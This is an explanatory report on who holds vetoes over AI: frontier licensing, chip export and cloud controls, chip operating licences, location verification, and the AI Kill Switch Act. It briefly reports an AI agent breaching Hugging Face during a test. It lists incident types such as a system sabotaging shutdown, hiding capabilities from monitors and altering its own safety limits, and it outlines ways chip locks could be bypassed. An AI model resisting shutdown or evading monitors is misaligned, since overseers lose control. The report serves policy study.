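# Licensing, compute controls and remote shutdown of AI: who holds the veto, and how it can be abused or shared

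## What a chokepoint is, and who can hold one over AI

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed several ways to stop a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system. A regulator could refuse a licence to train or release it. A state could keep chips from the firm that wants to build it, or a manufacturer could make chips that stop working unless their permission is renewed. A group of states could also agree on the means to halt such work everywhere. Each of these gives someone a veto, which has force only over people who depend on what it can stop. A veto strong enough to stop a dangerous system is also strong enough to coerce those who depend on that system. An official who can switch off a model because it is attacking computer networks can also threaten to switch it off because its owner has lost political favour, or because a foreign government that relies on it has voted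 against the official's wishes. The proposals differ over who should hold this power, what should limit it, and whether anyone should build it at all.

A *chokepoint* is a point in a network or supply chain that others must pass through and that one party can close. A supplier with many rivals is not a chokepoint, because its customers can go elsewhere. A bottleneck that no one can deliberately close is not one either. The *key holder* is the person or body whose consent or order decides whether a chip, model or firm may keep operating. The key holder need not be the firm at the chokepoint, since a company may make an indispensable machine while a government decides who can buy it.

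### Why compute is the usual target

*Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty control mechanisms, gives three reasons why regulators target it. Compute is detectable because a large training run needs buildings, machinery and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because a state can keep advanced chips from a buyer. It is quantifiable because the number of operations roughly indicates how capable a model will be. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to withhold, largely because anyone with a copy of a file can make another.

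The third property is the weakest, so controls on who has the chips are more reliable than controls on how they are used. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but a developer can get a capable model without crossing that threshold. Ansari lists the routes: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring the abilities of a large model to a smaller one, enlarging a model after its first training, or using more computation when the model answers. Authorities in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have also relied on the figures that developers report, with no independent technical check.

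Chips lend themselves to control because so few firms make them. The far end of the supply chain is lithography, which uses light to print a circuit's pattern onto silicon. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML says in its *Strategic report* for 2025 that it is currently the only manufacturer of them in the world.

The foundry, a factory that makes chips designed by other firms, comes next. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) held a record 72.5% of the pure-play foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Counterpoint Research, another research firm, put the share at 75% in the third quarter (Lahiri, *What Is Going On With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*).

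These percentages cover phone chips and much else besides AI, and they depend on how the analyst defines the market. IDC (2026), which uses a wider definition, expected TSMC's share to reach 44% this year. For AI, the relevant market is the most advanced production, where TSMC leads but has competitors. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had chips from the new 2-nanometre generation on the market in the first quarter, ahead of TSMC. Losing access to TSMC would badly hurt every large AI developer, but ASML is the only point in the chain with no substitute.

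The chip designers come next. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that Nvidia's products account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. The next group is the owners of the finished hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Those companies can cut off their access remotely.

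The United States has jurisdiction over most of the chokepoints. Nvidia and the five large owners are American, and TSMC's plant in Arizona already makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which puts part of the foundry stage under American law. Washington needs Dutch cooperation to control lithography machines. China has its own chip designer, Huawei, and its own foundry, SMIC, which had about 5% of the foundry market in the third quarter.

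How quickly a key holder's action takes effect depends on the stage at which they act. A ban on lithography machines affects only chips that have yet to be made, while a cloud company can close an account immediately. The effect also depends on whom the action covers. The world has computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that frontier developers use less than half of it. If so, a halt that bound only those companies would leave most of the hardware running.

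### Four levers

Frontier licensing requires a public authority's permission before the most capable models are trained or released. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum on American powers, distinguishes licences for hardware, for creating a model and for spreading it, and concludes that a full regime would almost certainly need new legislation. One candidate is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Under the bill, companies would need a new federal department's authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, and its approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill remains in committee, and President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing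 before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

Governments already use the allocation of chips and cloud capacity as a chokepoint. American exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department to sell advanced chips to China, and the department can also require a single company to get a licence for a named item, without a general rule, by sending it an *is-informed letter*. The Institute for Law & AI identifies the Defense Production Act as a domestic counterpart. This Korean War statute lets the president allocate materials and services for national defence. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and the renewal described in the institute's memorandum ran only to September 2025. Rationing chips among AI developers would also extend the use of the statute further than anyone has yet tried.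 Cloud companies need no such authority to suspend accounts, and they do so routinely, but a customer can split its work among several providers or move to one in another country.

Remote disablement means stopping or slowing a chip, machine or model from a distance, by sending an order or withholding permission. For chips, the usual proposal is an *operating licence*, a signed, expiring digital permission without which the chip stops or slows down. Ansari judges that this still needs research and development, but that the larger obstacle is political, because the power to disable other countries' chips would be a single point of leverage that many states would refuse to accept.

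A company that hosts its own AI model can stop serving it, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order it to. But a large system runs across many machines, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that no single button could turn one off. The bill covers only systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing, and only where an operator offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the event behind the bill, the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI's models, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. On 26 November the bill was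 still in committee.

An international *off switch* would combine the other levers across borders. No such arrangement exists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting frontier AI on demand. Barnett and Scher want states to build this capacity before they agree that they need it. A security executive quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* compares a universal switch to shutting down the internet worldwide, but he had in mind the many agents companies already use, whereas Barnett and Scher would work mainly through specialised chips.

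| Lever | What the key holder withholds | Who would hold the key | How fast it acts | Whether the key holder can undo it | Whom it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to train or release a model | Legal permission | A national regulator or a new department | At once for a project that has not begun; otherwise after a revocation and any appeal | Yes, by granting the licence, though the developer does not get the lost time back | Developers abroad, models below the threshold, open-weight models already published |
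| Allocation of chips and cloud capacity | New hardware, or access to rented hardware | Export authorities, chip makers, cloud companies | Cloud: at once. Chips: as the buyer's need for new ones grows | Yes, but the buyer may have found another supplier | Owners of chips already delivered, smugglers, customers of suppliers outside the key holder's control |
| Remote disablement of chips or models | A renewed permission, or continued service | The chip maker, the company hosting the model, or a government that can order either | Hosted model: potentially minutes. Chip: when its current permission expires | Usually; not if the mechanism destroys the chip | Chips without the mechanism, copies of a model on other people's machines |
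| International off switch | The ability to do frontier AI work in any member state | States acting together, or a body they create | Unknown; it depends on how quickly the members agree | Yes, if the members can agree to resume | States outside the agreement, undeclared chips |

Open-weight models appear in the last column in more than one form because they limit what the holder of a chokepoint can control. An open-weight model is one whose parameters its developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. No company can withdraw it, and American export rules generally do not apply to published software.

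### Before or after, on or off

The levers differ in whether they act before or after the event. A veto that stops a training run, sale or release in advance has to be based on a forecast, while one that stops a system already in operation can be based on what the system has done. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary may issue an order only after determining that an incident has occurred. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct would count, and so would an AI system's sabotage of an instruction to shut it down, even if no one was harmed. The sabotage trigger is an attempt to let the Secretary act before a harm that would leave nobody able to respond.

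Vetoes also differ in what happens when the key holder does nothing. A *default-on* system runs until someone orders it to stop, while a *default-off* system stops unless someone renews its permission. This distinction is independent of whether the veto is used before or after the event. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes a bill Anthropic has lobbied for, under which an outside evaluator would report a serious danger to the Commerce Department, which would take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the release. This veto is default-on even though the judge can act before the release, because the model goes out if nobody intervenes. A chip with an operating licence is default-off, but the key holder can use the veto after the event by refusing to renew the permission of an operator who has misused the chip.

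If an agency loses its signing key, closes or cannot be reached, chips that are off by default stop working for everyone who relies on them, including people who have done nothing wrong. Systems that are on by default keep running, including any dangerous ones. The default also affects how a key holder could coerce an operator. To shut down a default-on system, the key holder has to issue an order with a date and a named target, which a court can examine. With a default-off system, the key holder can simply delay approval, and unless the law treats delay as a decision, the operator has nothing to appeal against.

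Even a default-on scheme, in which the government must act to shut a system down, can keep the system off by default once the government has acted. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can then go to a federal appeals court. The bill requires the company to preserve the model's weights (its learned parameters), so the system could be restored if the court found the order unlawful.

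Four positions have formed around these choices. The first is to give a national government the veto, through licences, shutdown orders or both. The second is not to build a veto at all, on the grounds that the power is too dangerous or too easily abused. The third is to build it and divide the keys under *m-of-n control*, where at least m of n key holders must agree before anything happens. The fourth is an international off switch. Barnett and Scher, who advocate it, rate the risk of a harmful lock-in, such as a lasting authoritarian regime, as moderate under their plan, the same rating they give to continued light regulation. Supporters of these positions disagree about whether licensed firms come to steer the authority that licenses them, whether governments use the veto for other ends, how readily suppliers cut customers off, and whether a chokepoint weakens as those it restricts find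 ways around it.

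## How a chip can be made to need permission to run

A government that controls chip sales loses most of its hold on a chip once the exporter has shipped it. An operating licence would extend that hold, because the chip would work only while it had a recent permission. The licence has to expire because nobody can be sure of getting a stop order to a chip in an unknown place, or to one whose owner has shielded it and keeps it off the internet. A default-off chip stops without an order when its licence runs out. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, compares this to a dead man's switch, such as the control that halts a train when the driver lets go, and sets out what Ansari considers the most detailed design for a default-off chip.

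### From request to expiry

The scheme relies on public-key cryptography, which uses a matched pair of keys. The authority keeps a private key and signs licences with it. The chip stores the public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one, so an owner who reads it out of the chip gains nothing. In Petrie's design, a renewal goes through these steps:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero. It generates a fresh random number, or *nonce* (a number used once), which goes to the owner.
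2. The owner sends the nonce to the authority. The chip itself need not be online.
3. If the authority agrees, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The chip checks the signature against its stored public key and checks that the licence matches the nonce. If both checks succeed, the allowance goes up by a fixed amount.
5. Each authorised operation takes one off the allowance. At zero, the chip stops doing essential work until a new licence arrives.

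The nonce stops an owner from copying one genuine licence and reusing it indefinitely. An old licence fails because the chip now requires a different number. Petrie calculates that even after trillions of licences, the chance of a new nonce matching an old one is below one in a trillion trillion.

The allowance is a number of operations, so a "30-day licence" means enough operations to keep a chip busy for 30 days. A chip running at half speed would take 60 days to use them. Turning the chip off erases any unused allowance. The authority controls the schedule by deciding how often to sign. The nonce alone does not show who has the chip or where it is, so the authority needs other records to decide whom to refuse. Petrie leaves open who the authority should be, but mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement as candidates.

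### One check or thousands

Petrie had earlier proposed a version of the off switch in firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. This version would be the quickest to introduce because it would use security features that chips already have. Nvidia's H100, for example, has cryptographic keys fused into it at manufacture and starts up only with validly signed firmware. It can also prove to an outsider what software it is running. Nvidia built these features so that cloud customers could share hardware safely, and they do not protect the chip from someone with physical access to it. Petrie acknowledges that a firmware check is also a single point of failure, because an attacker who gets past it has full use of the chip.

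The 2025 design replaces this single check with thousands of small *security blocks* spread across the chip. Each block generates its own nonce, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance. Each also controls a small but necessary part of the chip's work, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control, and repeat this on each chip. Petrie aims to protect groups of 10,000 or more chips against a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion, so unlocking a single chip in a laboratory would not defeat the design.

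The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks this is a tight budget, because the circuits that protect payment cards against similar attacks need much more room. But even if the blocks were five times as large, they would use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors. Ansari's objection therefore matters more for cost and design effort than for whether the blocks would fit.

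Ansari also describes a design that puts all the checks in one extra processor inside a sealed enclosure, which can permanently disable the chip if someone breaks in. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but it brings back the single point of failure. Everything entering or leaving the chip would also have to pass through that processor, and nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip.

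None of these off switches exists as a working device, according to the literature Ansari surveyed. Chips like the H100 do have security features, and some commercial products can lock part of a processor. Intel On Demand, for example, lets Intel control which features of a processor a customer can use. The research organisation RAND has described a similar scheme for AI chips, in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

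These products show that a manufacturer can sell a chip with a lock on it. They are weak evidence of how well the lock would hold against a smuggler, because Intel's customers have contracts with Intel and reasons to keep them. Ansari proposes setting the security standard according to the attacker. For companies and criminal groups, breaking the lock has to cost more than complying. A state with its own chip laboratory could probably break the locks on some chips, but doing it to thousands one at a time is implausible, and inspectors could look for traces of tampering. A state would pose a greater danger by introducing a hidden flaw during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then have it.

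### How long a refusal takes to work

Suppose an authority issues 30-day licences and decides on Monday to shut down an operator whose chips all renewed on Sunday. The chips keep running for another 29 days, and the operator could use them for the project the authority wants to stop. If the renewal dates are spread evenly over the month, one-thirtieth of the chips stop each day, and half are still running after 15 days.

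A shorter licence lets the authority stop a chip sooner, but makes every user more dependent on its servers. If a licence lasts *T* and owners top it up every *r*, a refusal takes effect within *T*, and a chip can keep running through an outage at the authority for at least *T* − *r*. With 30-day licences topped up weekly, every chip can run for at least 23 days without the authority, so a two-week outage would stop none of them. With one-day licences topped up every 12 hours, a refusal takes effect within a day, but chips begin to stop once the authority has been offline for 12 hours. After a full day, every chip in the scheme has stopped, including those in hospitals and banks.

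Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to restore communications by another route, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. The authority would then have to sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

Short licences also make threats more effective, since a user with only a day left has little time to find other chips or go to court. Waiting for even a one-day licence to expire takes longer than closing a cloud account, so the operating licence is most useful for chips that no cooperative company controls, where there would otherwise be no veto.

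The authority's private key becomes a target, because anyone who stole it could issue valid licences, and the off switch would no longer restrain them or their customers. Petrie would build the public key into the chip's permanent circuitry so that nobody could change it after manufacture. The authority then could not replace a compromised key in chips it had already released, though using a different key for each batch would limit the damage. Petrie also suggests requiring several parties to sign together, a form of m-of-n control. Because losing every copy of the private key would disable the chips permanently, Petrie would keep backups in several places, and each would need to be guarded.

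### Finding out where a chip is

An authority that wants to renew licences only for chips in permitted countries has to know where the chips are. The usual method of *location verification* relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It may be much closer, because network equipment and indirect cable routes add delay.

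The time a chip takes to answer a server can show that the chip is nearby, but not that it is far away. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said on 30 November that servers containing Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, were units it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Shanghai is about 3,700 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least 37 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, however good its connection. A chip that answers in 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Shanghai, but one that takes 50 milliseconds could be there or in Malaysia on a congested line.

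The test is also imprecise. A circle of 1,000 km around Kuala Lumpur includes Singapore and much of Sumatra, so the authority would need servers in several places to narrow the location to the area where their circles overlap. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years. However many servers there are, one millisecond of delay still corresponds to 100 km, and no realistic network could distinguish a chip in Singapore from one across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor.

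An owner can make a chip seem farther from the server by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer, because no signal travels faster than light. To fake a nearby location, the owner would need to put a copy of the chip's secret key in a device near the server, so the method depends on how well the chip protects that key. It is easier for a smuggler to keep the chip offline so that it never answers. A missing answer is suspicious only if the authority has a list of chips that should answer, and the chip still works offline. Some researchers have therefore proposed combining the two mechanisms, so that a chip would lose some or all of its functions if nobody could verify its location.

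Location verification is closer to use than the off switch. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reports that developers have demonstrated the delay method on H100s. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also says that working prototypes run on those chips. Both sources favour a legal requirement for location checks. A demonstration on machines whose owners cooperate does not show how the method would perform across a million chips whose owners might prefer to hide them.

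### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-step scale. *Currently deployable* mechanisms exist as production systems or functional prototypes, and *near-term* ones still need engineering but not basic research. *Requires R&D* covers plausible ideas without working prototypes, and *speculative* covers concepts with no clear route to construction. Ansari based the ratings on published work, not device tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

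| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off cloud customers | Currently deployable | Customers can move abroad or use their own chips |
| Limits on networking between chips | Near-term for outside limits on the size of clusters; speculative inside the chip | New training methods need far less communication |
| Location verification | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware | Secret keys must stay secret in an owner's hands |
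| Off switch built into the chip | Requires R&D | New chips take years to design and to displace old ones |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Few states would accept another state's control |

Networking limits leave each chip running but restrict how fast it can exchange data with other chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so such a limit would make a large cluster much less useful. In one proposal, a chip could communicate at full speed only with a pre-approved group and at less than 1 gigabyte per second with any other chip. An owner could still use the chips for smaller jobs. But researchers have found ways to train models with about a hundredth of the communication that large runs used to need, and start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet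 connections between continents. Those models are small compared with frontier models, and nobody knows whether the methods will keep up with the frontier, but the trend makes on-chip networking limits a poor thing to spend years developing.

Any mechanism that needs new hardware would be slow to take effect. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. A programme that began this month would therefore finish between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, owners of older chips could keep using them without permission. Firmware controls could arrive sooner, but owners who do not want to be controlled would have little reason to install them.

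### What the Chip Security Act would require

The closest thing to a legal mandate for any of this is the *Chip Security Act*, a bill that Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025, though it deals with chips' location rather than permission to run. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced AI chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported. Holders of export licences would have to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been the target of tampering. The department could also check the location and ownership of exported chips and keep a record of each one's location and user.

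The bill leaves the choice of method largely to Commerce. It requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, and its definition of a security mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, notes that periodic site audits could serve for data centres not connected to the internet. The act as drafted would also accept companies' statements about where their chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Such statements are a much weaker check, because a company that diverts chips can sign a false one but can't make a chip in Shanghai respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds. A future Commerce Department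 could therefore meet the requirement with either a strong check or paperwork.

The bill's second stage comes closer to an off switch. Within a year, Commerce would have to study further mechanisms, including ways to verify what chips are being used for and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The study would have to estimate each method's costs, its effect on performance, the risk of new security holes and the cost of defeating it. If the Secretary found a mechanism appropriate, the department would have to require it within two years of finishing the study. The bill does not itself require chips that the government can slow or stop, but Commerce could impose that requirement about three years after enactment without another vote in Congress. The text tells the department to prioritise confidentiality in the second stage, but does not specify who could order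 a chip's functions changed or how an owner could appeal.

The act's wording may have changed since. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other export measures. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to keep all three in the final package, with the last approval coming on 3 December from the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. People familiar with the talks told her that the changes were minimal, but she describes the act as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", and inventory monitoring could be a weaker test than a signal from the chip. As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

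### The dispute over whether tracking is feasible

The bill's sponsors said from the start that the technology existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade body, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, has since told *MIT Technology Review* that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives in private, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, according to Newsroom America.

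Foster's account is hearsay from a supporter of the bill, but he is a physicist who has designed chips, and his account fits the public record. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as having said that software for location verification was "technically feasible to develop", and Ansari's rating is consistent with that. The trade associations' more defensible argument is that the method should be proven in a worldwide deployment before the law requires it. The Action Fund replies that companies that oppose deployment are asking for evidence that only deployment can supply. One solution would be a trial on exports to a few countries, which the bill's flexible wording seems to allow, although the 180-day deadline leaves little time. Nvidia also objects in principle to any kill switch in a chip, but that is a separate issue, since a chip can report its position without letting anyone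 turn it off.

Nvidia has meanwhile begun to require some tracking itself. On 30 November, it announced that *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The announcement came the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in the House about chips that had reached China. The software lets neoclouds prove the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, and Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 chips. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Bloomberg's reporters described the announcement as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

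The move weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate, but it does much less to show that tracking catches smugglers. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes a TechCrunch report that Fleet Intelligence sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. A customer who had sent servers on to Shanghai would not run the software on them, and an auditor would notice only by comparing the customer's records with a list of what it had bought. Nvidia says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, which would help with that comparison. The requirement also covers only neoclouds, and 100,000 chips are probably no more than a few per cent of the world's AI compute.

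Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors. Before the bill was introduced in 2025, he told Reuters that he wanted regulators to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill kept the tracking but left the startup block for study. If it passes this month, the government could find a diverted chip but not switch it off (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026). In the new year, Foster plans to introduce legislation that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify that licence before it could connect.

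## The case for a government veto: licensing and shutdown orders

Foster's planned bill would make the government the key holder for chips. Most of the other proposals in Washington would give it a veto over the companies that build and run AI models, either by requiring a licence in advance or by letting an official order a shutdown. Supporters of the two approaches give similar reasons for wanting the government to have this power.

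### Why supporters want the state to decide

A company that releases a dangerous model keeps the profits, but much of the damage can fall on people who had no say in the release. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the July test and could only defend its own network once the agent attacked. A court can order compensation afterwards, but no company can pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Smith (2024), then a policy analyst at RAND, explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that licensing has support because, where the harm could be severe, a rule that applies before it happens may work better than liability.

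Companies also find it hard to slow down alone, because a company that pauses while its rivals continue loses customers and staff. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a slower pace, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A rule that applied to all of them would remove each one's reason to wait for the others to slow down first. Trump dismissed the executives' calls and described the claim that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax". Even if he is wrong about that, an American rule can end the race only among companies subject to American law, and a Chinese developer could keep going.

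Supporters' best argument is that without a statute, officials would still act in an emergency, using whatever law was at hand. Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models in June. Other emergency measures may not be available at all. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to a runaway AI system quickly. If companies did not cooperate, they conclude, the realistic route would be through the courts. On this view, a statute written in advance can name the official, set the conditions and provide an appeal, which nobody will have time to do during a crisis.

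That is a good reason to write a statute, but a new statute does not by itself take away the old powers. Nothing in Lieu's bill, for example, limits the use of export law against AI models, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could keep using export law instead.

### How a licence would work

The best-known early proposal for frontier licensing is *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Such abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and copies of a model can spread quickly. The paper proposes that governments set safety standards and require developers to register and report, and it discusses licensing as one way to enforce the standards. Later that year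 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a legislative framework that included licences for advanced models.

Smith describes how a government could license each stage of a model's life. Microsoft, which supplied the computing for ChatGPT, would need a licence for its data centres. OpenAI would need a licence to train a frontier model there and another to offer the model to customers. Alternatively, a government could require only the deployment licence and refuse it if the developer had trained the model unsafely. Smith thinks this could leave gaps, because a foreign state might steal the model from a badly protected data centre before the developer applied to release it.

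The campaign group ControlAI proposes a more detailed scheme in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Developers would need a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure that the EU's AI Act uses. Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so a site with about 100 of them would need a licence, although it would have to run continuously for more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The low threshold would make it harder to hide a large run by splitting it among small sites, but the regulator would also have to license many operators who have nothing to do with frontier AI. A third licence would cover developers who build applications on a licensed model, with automatic approval unless they significantly increase the model's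 abilities.

An applicant for a training licence would have to present plans for reducing the risks, including a procedure for shutting the model down. ControlAI would also forbid any system without a *safety case*, a robust argument for why the AI will not use its dangerous capabilities. The developer would therefore have to show that the model is safe, whereas regulators usually have to show that a product is dangerous before they can stop it.

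But a regulator needs a reliable way to check the argument. Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was still at an early stage and that leading developers kept finding new abilities in models they had already released. If the tests are poor, the regulator has to choose between refusing models that may be harmless and approving models on weak evidence. ControlAI would rather refuse them, and says nobody should develop a system without a safety case. It would also ban AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. Read literally, that ban would stop a developer from using a coding assistant to build its next model.

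A licence would carry conditions for as long as it lasted. Smith's list includes protection against theft of the model, checks on who inside the company can use it, regular tests during training, and monitoring after release. ControlAI's scheme would require cloud companies to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. If a developer broke the prohibitions, the regulator could withdraw its licences, prosecute it and delete its AI systems. Deletion is a risky sanction because a developer who later won an appeal could not get its systems back.

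Smith saw no perfect home for such a regulator in the American government. Commerce had experience with export controls and AI testing, and the Department of Energy had supercomputers and experts on nuclear secrets. He thought any candidate would need technical staff, money and above all speed, and that badly written rules could entrench a few powerful companies. Sanders and Casar's bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). ControlAI has also backed a smaller measure, Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's American director, called it "a great step in the right direction" and said that the risk of human extinction would need more work.

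### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives sets two size tests, $100 million in training compute and $500 million in revenue. The revenue test counts only the previous calendar year, so a company whose first large model came out this year would be exempt until at least next January, however dangerous the model was.

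Within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, the Homeland Security Secretary would have to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system, acting through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary would have to consider the cost to small businesses, the system's capabilities and how its operator makes the weights available, but the bill sets no minimum for the thresholds. The official who issues the shutdown orders could therefore later extend them to many more companies, although systems that an operator offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would remain exempt.

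Every covered company would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from answering requests;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The power to suspend accounts is broader than the bill's title suggests. It covers any account that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, a violation of law or a violation of the company's own terms of service. An emergency order can include any of the four actions, so the Secretary could order the company to cut off named customers and leave the model running for everyone else. The only limit in the clause is that the action must be proportionate to the incident.

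The Act's text requires the Secretary only to consider a rule that companies be able to *throttle* a system, meaning slow it down, although Lieu's office and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* both say the Act would require this ability. The rule would be part of a set of graduated responses that would include disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. CISA would decide whether companies must have any option less drastic than stopping a system.

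### From incident to order

The bill defines four kinds of *covered incident*: sabotage of a shutdown instruction; unintended conduct that does great harm; a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples of this last kind include a system changing its own safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own weights.

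Only one of the four incidents requires harm, so the Secretary can act early. But a goal that nobody intended is a low bar for software that regularly misunderstands its instructions. An agent that deletes the wrong files because it misread its task might meet the definition, though a proportionate response would be small.

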